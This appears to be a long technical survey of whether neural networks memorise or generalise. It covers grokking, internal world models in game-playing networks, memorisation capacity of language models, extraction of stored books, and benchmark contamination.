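Grokking can occur without weight decay, so Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent itself also favours the generalising circuit, though less strongly than weight decay does. This fits the observation, repeated in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), that the transition tends to come later and be less sharp without weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which the delay can persist without weight decay, while regularisation determines whether the network can reach a given level of test performance.

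Recent work disagrees about how closely weight decay controls the time to generalisation. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay, and reports that modular addition follows it. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, compares 384 training configurations on modular arithmetic and finds a weaker relationship. Doubling weight decay cut the time to generalisation by about 36%, compared with the 50% that Kim's formula implies. Doubling the training data cut it by about 75%. Kataria's formula for the time to generalisation left more than a quarter of the variation unexplained.

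The timing of grokking also depends on the training method. Liu and Lu found that stronger weight decay generally brought earlier grokking with the optimisers AdamW and Muon, but saw no clear trend with Adam. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) attributes most of the apparent difference in speed between transformers and simpler networks to the optimiser and regularisation.

### Measuring complexity during training

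If training replaces a table with a rule, some measure of the network's complexity should fall, and researchers often use the weight norm as that measure. In one of Varma and colleagues' runs, the norm had peaked by step 200, when training accuracy was already perfect, and then fell as the algorithm grew stronger. Kataria also found that the norm shrank steadily during the transition. But it rose in the experiments by Kumar and Prieto, so it can't be a general measure of how much a network has memorised. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the causal link between norm and delayed generalisation unclear.

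Another approach is to examine how strength is distributed among the independent patterns in each layer's weights. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) summarises this distribution with an exponent and tracks it long after grokking. Test accuracy eventually fell substantially as the average exponent moved away from about 2. Weight decay reduced the fall in a simple feed-forward network. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports a similar late collapse, but finds that the relevant change in the distribution occurs when grokking begins. The exponent is therefore not yet a reliable sign of memorisation, and neither it nor the norm measures how many bits are needed to describe a network.

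### Does a small norm mean a short description?

A lower weight norm does not by itself make a network more compact. Halving every weight in a network of the kind Lyu and colleagues study cuts the squared norm to a quarter, but leaves the network's answers the same and its description about as long. A network with many small, irregular weights can also have a lower norm than one with a single large weight, yet take far more bits to write down.

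The PAC-Bayes bounds offer a more useful comparison. Suppose the prior draws each weight from a bell curve centred on zero with spread σ, and the trained network still works when random errors of the same spread disturb its weights. The divergence that stands in for description length is then

KL = ‖w‖² / (2σ²)

where ‖w‖ is the weight norm. Take 10,000 weights of size 0.1. If the network tolerates errors of 0.1, the divergence is 5,000 nats, or about 7,200 bits. If it tolerates errors of only 0.01, the divergence is a hundred times larger, although the norm is the same. Halving all the weights also halves the errors they can tolerate, so with σ halved to match, the divergence doesn't change. A short description therefore follows from weights that are small compared with the errors they can tolerate.

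A solution with a small norm is useful only if it suits the task. Lyu and colleagues trained a simple network on examples with 100,000 inputs each, where only three inputs determined the label. In this design, weight decay favours using few inputs. Specifying three inputs and the direction in which each counts takes about 53 bits, compared with 256 bits for the labels of the 256 training examples. The network grokked this task, but the same design failed when the labels depended on a mixture of all the inputs. Test accuracy reached 100% early and later fell to nearly 50%, which they call "misgrokking", because the preference for few inputs was wrong for this task.

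### What grokking can show about world models

These tasks are unusual because an exact, short rule covers every case. In their account, Varma and colleagues also assume that every circuit either stores answers and develops quickly or implements an efficient algorithm and develops slowly. They expect language models and other realistic systems to contain many circuits that vary widely in how efficient they are and how quickly they develop.

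If every new situation adds something that no rule can predict, even the best solution needs a larger weight norm as the data grows. In the corridor where a coin toss for each cell decides which button means "right", any successful agent has to store the result for every cell, so no algorithm with a fixed weight norm can solve the task. Where a short rule exists, weight decay may still favour stored answers if the training set is below the critical size.

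Modular addition also involves no environment, so a network that has learned it can't have a world model in the mechanism sense, however compact its algorithm is. Even when the task does involve an environment, a preference for compact solutions doesn't necessarily lead to such a model. In the ordinary corridor, the one-line rule has a smaller weight norm than a large table, and probably a smaller one than a component that simulates each step. Weight decay could therefore replace the table with a rule that makes no predictions.

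## What is found inside trained game players and sequence models

To learn whether a network has a world model in the mechanism sense, researchers have to look inside it. Most study board games and puzzles, where they know the true state at every moment and can compare it with what the network computes.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers run the network on many inputs and record its activations. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact about the world from those activations, such as which piece stands on a given square. A linear probe only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so it can do little computation itself. Because any network's activations retain some information about the input, researchers compare the probe's accuracy with that of a probe trained on a network with random weights, or on the raw input.

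Researchers also intervene on the network's activations, because a probe can be accurate even if the network doesn't use the information it decodes. They change the activations mid-run so that the probe decodes a different state, then check whether the output fits the new state. In a related method, activation patching, they replace some activations with those from a run on a slightly different input. If the output changes a lot, the replaced activations carried information that the output depended on.

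### A board inside a network that sees only moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each new disc flips any line of opposing discs that it traps. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, such as C5 and D6, to predict a legal next move. The model was given no rules and no board, and each square was just a separate symbol.

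One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 games between human experts. In new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second version's was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, the researchers removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and trained another network on 20 million of the rest. Its error rate was 0.02% on sequences it had never seen, so a table of stored games can't explain its performance.

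They then trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. The table shows the lowest error rate in any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Expert games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

For the network trained on random games, the nonlinear probe got about one square per board wrong. To test whether the network used the board state the probe read, the researchers altered its activations until the probe reported a different disc on one square, then compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. On average, 0.12 moves per position were wrong, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. For boards that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. These boards are the best evidence against a table, because a table keyed on games has no row for them.

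In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found why the linear probes had failed. The probes looked for black and white discs, but the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, and that player's colour changes with every move. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right about 99.6% of the time. The researchers could then flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a single vector to the activations in each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a representation, since the network may store the same facts in another form.

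By the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, the only part of this board that counts as learned is who owns each disc. Ownership depends on all the flips so far, and no linear function of the moves gives it. Whether a square is empty follows directly from the list of moves, so a linear function could read it from the input.

Later work supports the basic finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled examples. *MetaOthello* (2026) extends the experiment to several sets of rules, under which the same moves produce different boards. The paper uses "world model" to mean a representation of the present state, not of what actions would do, and Othello-GPT has a world model in this narrower sense. Othello-GPT has no goal and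 does not need to compare the results of different moves. It recomputes the board from the full list of moves at every turn, so it meets the "updates" part of the mechanism sense only loosely.

The board representation explains only part of what the network does. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough to find legal moves when few squares are empty. But changing the represented board late in the game still changed the predicted moves, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network probably uses the board and simpler rules together. A successful intervention shows that a representation affects the output, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms.

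*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board, but cautions against inferring broader claims about understanding from this. A system can reason well with a model it has acquired and still be unable to acquire another in a particular way.

### Chess positions that no table could list

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on 530 million chess positions from human games. Stockfish, a chess engine that searches through possible continuations, supplied an estimated chance of winning for every legal move. The trained network estimates the value of each legal move without such a search and plays the move with the highest estimate. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against humans on the website Lichess,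 and 2299 against other programs.

Ruoss and colleagues argue that this can't be recall, because almost every game soon reaches positions that nobody has recorded. In a test set of new games, 14.7% of positions also appeared in training, mostly from the first few moves. Of 10,000 chess puzzles, only 1.33% started from a position in the training data, yet the network solved 95.4%. It therefore solved at least 94% of the puzzles from starting positions it had not seen.

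The network's parameters could hold the best move for every training position if they did not also have to store the positions themselves. Naming one of about 30 legal moves takes 5 bits, so the moves would take about 2.6 billion bits, and the parameters could hold 4.3 billion bits at 16 bits each. It is the network's play on unseen positions, rather than its capacity, that rules out a lookup table.

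These findings don't rule out a nearest-neighbour method, although it would need an unusually good measure of similarity, since moving one piece can change the best move. They also don't show that the network looks ahead, because it might instead recognise many patterns that tend to go with good moves.

### Looking ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) searched for look-ahead in the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. They studied only the network, which can choose a move in one pass without external search. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

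In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information stored at h4 should matter before the knight has moved. The researchers replaced the activations for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered board. In a middle layer, replacing the activations for the third move's square (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's square and the altered square, the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

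They also found one number in the network that controls how much information passes from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting it to zero had an effect at least as large as lowering a probability from 50% to 18%. A probe identified the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. A table that lists the best move for each position doesn't need to represent later moves, so these results are good evidence that the network does something other than look up moves in such a table.

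Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play in each puzzle, and chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and also processes alternative lines, but that its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

A network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, checked which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles where an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. Tests like those of Jenner and colleagues showed that look-ahead was still working in these positions, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy.

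The correct move was usually part of a sacrifice, and the network tended to choose a quieter one instead. When the researchers adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The training objective did not cause these errors, because the search that produces the network's training targets put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. A wrong move therefore does not prove that a network lacks a model, and finding a model inside a network is not enough to predict its moves.

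### Planning in an agent trained without a model

Leela learned from the results of a search, so it may have learned to imitate one. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that had no search to imitate and no separate component for predicting its environment. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

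The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes trained on the agent's activations did far better than probes trained on the board itself. Together, the predictions for all squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The agent seemed to extend these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the routes became more accurate. Waiting gives the agent no new information about the board, so a lookup table indexed by the current board would not benefit from it.

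For the interventions, the researchers built 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route. The researchers added the probes' weights to the activations for a few squares, to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

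| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random changes of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| Box's path | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

Random changes sometimes worked too, but in most cases they were much less effective, which shows that the agent acts on the routes the probes found. This is some of the strongest evidence for a world model in the mechanism sense, because the agent represents future events in its environment, revises those representations and uses them to choose actions. It also shows that "model-free" describes how engineers build and train an agent, not necessarily what the agent learns.

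The agent's design may have helped it learn to plan, since its memory has the same grid layout as the board and it performs three rounds of computation before each step. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in another type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

Evidence from a larger world is weaker. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find food and water and avoid predators in ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 grid of which an agent sees only a small part. The agents explored each new arena in loops and later returned directly to places where they had found food. A linear probe of an agent's memory could predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance.

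However, training had also rewarded these agents for reporting their current position. Agents trained without this extra task performed just as well in small arenas, but the probe did no better than chance on them. The probe's predictions of future position might also reflect regular habits of movement. The researchers relied on probes and did not alter the stored positions to see whether the agent changed course. In an account of the work for Harvard's Kempner Institute, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) acknowledge that telling planning from simpler strategies by watching behaviour is very difficult. An agent walking towards food may have planned its route, or it may be deciding step by step.

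### Many local rules

A network can also work with neither a table nor a model. In the hundred-cell corridor, the rule "if you are in the first half and the goal is in the second, go right" covers 2,500 of the 9,900 cases, and a matching rule covers the opposite direction. Dividing each half in two, and then each quarter, brings the total to 14 rules, which together answer 88% of all cases correctly. These rules fail the row test for a lookup table, and they aren't a model either, because they don't represent the effect of a step and none of them applies to the whole corridor.

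Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found something similar in four language models that had learned arithmetic from ordinary text. They gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and used activation patching to find the parts that mattered. In Llama3-8B, these parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance on prompts it answered correctly. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough.

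Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Suppose that, for 226 − 68, a second neuron raises the scores of answers ending in 8 and a third raises the scores of answers between 130 and 160. Only 158 fits all three patterns, so it gets the highest score, although no single neuron does the subtraction.

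The researchers classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation as following rules of this sort. The labels are approximate, because a rule had to fit only a little over 60% of the prompts that most strongly activated the neuron. But the result is hard to reconcile with a lookup table, because there are about 500,000 additions of two whole numbers with a sum of at most 1,000, far more than the number of neurons involved. The rules also differ from the single periodic method that small networks learn for addition modulo 113. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorisation or a robust algorithm.

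A network can use rules of this kind alongside a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite studies showing that Othello-GPT uses various brittle rules of thumb as well as its internal representation of the board. They suggest treating an approximate match with their definition of a world model as evidence of a model that explains only part of the network's behaviour.

A network that is not a lookup table may therefore have a single world model that it uses everywhere, a world model that other parts of the network sometimes override, or a collection of local rules with no world model.

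### Good predictions from incoherent maps

A network that predicts almost perfectly may still lack a consistent model of its world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested transformers trained on routes through a city's streets. The models were good at predicting possible next turns, but their outputs implied incoherent street maps.

For example, suppose a model learns from lists of steps that start in cell 1 of the five-cell corridor, where steps beyond either end are impossible. In cells 2, 3 and 4, the next step can go either way, so a model that confuses these cells still predicts every possible next step correctly. The error appears only in longer sequences, such as three steps to the right, which are possible from cell 2 but not from cell 3.

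The paper therefore checks longer continuations. If two routes end at the same place, a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. A model trained on random walks through the streets scored 100% when the test covered only the next step, but 50% when the test covered all the continuations needed to tell places apart.

The same paper compared the two versions of Othello-GPT by repeatedly replacing a model's chosen move with another legal one. The version trained on random games still played almost perfectly, while the version trained on expert games failed immediately. Yet the nonlinear probe had read about 90% of the squares correctly from the expert version. Probes check one position at a time, and a high average score can hide errors that matter as soon as the game becomes unfamiliar. The comparison also suggests that training data affects whether a given network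 design learns a coherent model.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests whether a network that predicts the motion of planets has learned the laws behind it. The test is to give the trained network a small amount of information about a new task and see how it extends the pattern. The network predicted orbits accurately, but when it had to predict the forces on the planets, the formula that best described its answers was nonsensical and bore no relation to Newton's law of gravity. In the paper, models that did better on tests of this kind also adapted better to new tasks that depended on the same world model.

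*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why gravity failed to appear even in a network trained on 20 billion tokens. It contrasts Kepler's geometric description of orbits with Newton's account of what causes them, and argues that a transformer's built-in biases guide which kind of model it learns. An ellipse can be used to predict a planet's position without mentioning force, so a network could fail a test for Newton's model and still have a usable model of orbits.

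Probes and interventions can both test only for representations that researchers have thought of. In Othello, chess and Sokoban, researchers could work out what to look for from the rules of the game. For most of what a large network does, nobody has a list of the states it ought to represent, so when a search finds nothing, the network could be using either a lookup table or a model in an unfamiliar form.

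## Memorisation measured in large language models

Researchers can measure how much of its training text a large language model has stored, even if they don't know what to look for inside the model. They can also test it on problems whose answers it can't have seen.

### Bits per parameter

A language model that completes a sentence from its training data may have stored the sentence or may just predict text well. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use compression to distinguish the two. A model that assigns a text probability p can compress it to about −log₂ p bits. If a reference model that captures only the general patterns of the language compresses a paragraph to 200 bits, and the trained model compresses it to 50, the trained model has memorised 150 bits of it. If both models predict the answer to a sum equally well, none of that answer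 counts as memorised.

"How much do language models memorize?" measured the limit by training small transformers on data with no patterns to learn. The models had 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and the data consisted of 64-token sequences, with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and each sequence 704 bits. The models memorised small datasets completely. With larger ones, the number of memorised bits levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, the content of about 35,700 sequences. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Because training may miss the best weights, these figures are lower limits on what the networks could hold.

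The researchers then repeated the experiment with deduplicated web text. Loss on new text rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity and fell quickly once the data exceeded it. One explanation they offer is that a model without room to store every example separately has to share information between examples, and so generalises. Models trained on the largest datasets could still complete some training sequences word for word, but they completed unseen sequences about as often, so exact completion of a short passage doesn't prove that the model stored it.

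Morris and colleagues call this grokking and say it begins when a model's capacity fills. But they compare models trained on different amounts of data, whereas grokking in the earlier experiments was a late change within a single training run. A network can also learn a rule before its capacity fills. Nanda and colleagues' network learned the rule for addition modulo 113 even though, at 3.6 bits per parameter, it had ample room for the complete table of sums.

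### Facts instead of strings

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a lower figure, about 2 bits per parameter, by counting facts. They invented people and gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. A birth date, chosen from 67,200 possibilities, takes about 16 bits, and all of a person's details, including the pronoun, take about 48.

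The two studies count different things. A random sequence of 64 tokens holds 704 bits, and every bit the model stores counts. A biography of similar length holds only about 48 bits of facts, and its wording doesn't count. In their main dataset, Allen-Zhu and Li described each person in constantly changing combinations of sentences, with about 11 trillion possible versions per person. A table keyed on the exact text would have needed a row for every version. The models instead stored facts in a form they could use, after some further training, to answer questions such as when a person was born. That form is closer to a table keyed on the person and the attribute.

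The amount of training differed too. The models trained on facts needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to store 2 bits per parameter, and with 100 exposures they stored only 1. In the random-string experiments, each sequence in a dataset of 35,700 would have appeared about 57,000 times. The gap between 3.6 and 2 bits per parameter therefore doesn't show that facts are harder to store than random strings.

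Later measurements are lower still. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and reports 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports 0.5 to 1 bits per parameter.

| Study | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | about 3.6 |
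| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts, 1,000 exposures | about 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts, 100 exposures | about 1 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | about 0.8 |
| *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* | 100-bit sequences | 0.5–1 |

All four studies find that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but capacity per parameter varies about sevenfold with the set-up. This matters for estimating the size of closed models from the facts they can recall, as *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) does.

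Ordinary training data may also lower the figure for facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the models' capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two.

### One model and its training text

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model is a convenient test case because Meta has published the size of its training set, 15 trillion tokens. Morris and colleagues give its size as about 7 terabytes, or 56 trillion bits. That is only 3.7 bits per token, so the figure is presumably for compressed text.

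At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store 28.8 billion bits, about 1/1,900 of its training text. Even if all 16 bits of every parameter stored training text, the model could hold only 1/440 of it, so it can't be a lookup table of its entire training text.

By the same estimate, the version with 70 billion parameters can store 252 billion bits. At the one bit per character that Shieber assumed for English, that is enough for over 900,000 books the length of *The Great Gatsby* (about 271,000 characters), if the model stored nothing else. We can't tell from capacity alone which books, if any, a model has stored.

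### Books inside the weights

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested whether 14 models with public weights had memorised text from 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They repeated this every ten characters through the book. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% for each of the 50 tokens.

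The table shows how much of two books lay within passages that a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 1% | The same, 50% | *Sandman Slim*, 1% | The same, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models had both books in their training data. Most of the models had stored little or nothing of most of the books, and the books they had stored heavily were often popular. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the sampled passages in the collection, but a model with a low average can still have stored a particular book almost whole.

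The researchers also made Llama 3.1 70B write out the first Harry Potter book, starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D". They generated the most probable continuation they could find, 50 tokens at a time, and fed the output back into the model. They intervened only to add chapter headings where the output would otherwise have ended. The result was nearly identical to the 304-page original, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

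When Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on a book published after the Llama models were trained, no passage reached a probability of even 10^−13 per cent, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. The models' general ability to predict text therefore doesn't explain the earlier result.

On these passages, the model behaves much like a lookup table keyed on the preceding text. But extracting the text can require a long prompt. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't stored a passage.

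### Memorisation during pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Because models are usually trained on most documents only once or a few times, it was unclear whether the delay seen in modular addition would also occur in pretraining. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training example as memorised once its loss became and stayed low. They then briefly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, programming and general questions.

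OLMoE learned different groups of examples at different times, and its scores on related test questions improved later. The delay was longer for groups it learned late. The model sends each input through a selection of smaller networks called experts, and the routes for different examples became more alike even after the loss had levelled off. This suggests the model was moving towards shared methods.

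However, low loss is a poor measure of memorisation. The paper notes that loss can settle before the model reaches later training data, because the model can already predict that data from what it has learned. By the compression measure, this would count as generalisation. The study therefore shows a delay between predicting training text well and doing well on tests, but not a switch from stored text to rules.

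Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, used a stricter measure. They selected passages that the finished Pythia models could continue word for word for 32 tokens, then examined how earlier versions of the models performed on them. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the loss on frequently repeated passages diverged from the loss on comparison passages by step 256. The loss on rare passages diverged by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model predicted over 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages correctly. Its score on a test of basic grammar first levelled off at about the same time.

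These models were therefore memorising while they learned grammar, or even before. Updates from other training text tended to erase the frequently repeated passages, so the models needed the repetitions to keep them. These updates interfered less with the rare passages, which may explain how a model can retain something it has seen only a few times. The sample was small, with 32 passages in each of four groups.

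A model can also lose and regain the ability to generalise during training. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave checkpoints of OLMo3 a few arithmetic questions whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence outputs 4, while one that does the subtraction outputs 8. The 32-billion-parameter model got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on common benchmarks stayed stable throughout.

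Wen and colleagues think shallow and general methods compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data affects which one wins. This is still a hypothesis, but the reversals show that a model can retain a shortcut long after learning a better method. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the boundary between memorisation and generalisation as gradual.

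### Altered problems and leaked tests

Changing a well-known problem should reveal whether a model has memorised its answer. Wen and colleagues made 200 variants of each of several puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. The smaller OLMo3 model, with 7 billion parameters, mostly gave the tempting answer throughout pretraining, while the larger one alternated between the tempting answer and the correct one.

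Researchers also reversed the labels in a classification task by marking good film reviews as negative in the prompt's examples. To label a new review correctly, a model has to follow the examples instead of the usual association. On one set of film reviews, small models kept to the usual labels, while large models often followed the reversed ones. These tests can rule out recall of a stored answer to the original question, but an error doesn't prove that the model recalled one. For example, a model that answers 10 cents is using a shortcut, not recalling the correct answer.

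Public benchmarks carry the opposite risk, because a model may pass by remembering the solution. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects, with tests that check each fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Another model questioned each of them for up to 15 turns, trying to get it to reveal details of the tasks. Each reproduced the original fix or specific wording from the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

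The audit also found flawed tests, which unintentionally work well as tests of memory. One task required a parameter called "edit_only" that was never clearly specified in the description. A programmer working only from the description could have fixed the fault and still failed the test. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. Of 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed, at least 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

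OpenAI found evidence that models do better on tasks they have seen, but the audit doesn't show how many of their successes depend on recall. A model could remember the name of a parameter and still have to work out the code. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. It later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken as well.

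Private test sets are less likely to leak into training data. Experts write the tasks for GDPval, a test of professional work, in private, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them, though it may have seen similar tasks elsewhere.

### Problems that nobody had solved

A model can't recall a solution to a problem that no one has solved. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of such problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to one of his conjectures from 1946. Such successes are hard to interpret because companies seldom disclose how many problems they tried.

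Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduced a more systematic test. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 important problems from the 652 Erdős problems that were still open in August. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It can use mathematical software and a collection of older papers, but not the internet.

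GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, Astra solved three more. All these attempts together cost over $220,000. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), none of the models Epoch AI had evaluated by then had a published knowledge cutoff later than June, and all of the solutions came after that month.

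This rules out retrieval of a stored solution much more firmly than an altered puzzle does. A table of training text would not contain the proof, and a default answer or a lucky guess would almost never pass Lean's checks. The many failures are weaker evidence about memorisation. A model may fail because the mathematics is too hard, or because it reaches its spending limit while writing the proof in Lean. The written proof of the OpenAI model's counterexample is 18 pages long, but the Lean version is 1.2 million lines.

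The models may still have relied on recall when they succeeded. Astra spent about 15 hours on each of its two solutions in the main test, and could draw on memorised theorems, papers in the collection and calculation software. Its solutions may have been new only in how they combined familiar steps. The test will also become less informative as solutions enter the training data of later models, so Epoch AI proposes comparing those models only on problems that were still unsolved at their training cutoff.

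### Recall and computation in the same model

The stored Harry Potter book and the new proofs come from different models, but other studies find both kinds of behaviour within one model. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) traces two models' answers to the documents that most influenced them, among 2.5 billion tokens of the models' training text. For factual questions, those documents often contained the answer, and each question depended on a largely different set. For simple mathematical problems, the documents usually didn't contain the answer. The same documents tended to influence many problems of the same type, often by showing how to solve them with a formula or code.

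*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) compares a model's outputs with how often related phrases occur together in its training data. The link was strongest for factual questions, the only tasks where it grew with model size. In translation and reasoning, larger models produced more novel outputs.

Both studies connect answers to training data, but neither shows what the network does when it produces an answer. Changing the weights gives more direct evidence. Merullo and colleagues applied the curvature method they had used to separate memorised images from ordinary ones to language models too. Removing the directions in the weights linked to memorised text consistently harmed the models' recall of facts, but the models could still find a fact in a passage in the prompt, and their logical reasoning held up.

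Arithmetic also got worse, even though it follows rules. This fits the finding by Nikankin and colleagues that language models do arithmetic with many narrow rules of thumb, but it could have another cause. The edit would damage weights that only a few inputs use, and those might hold either stored answers to particular sums or a general procedure that only arithmetic needs.
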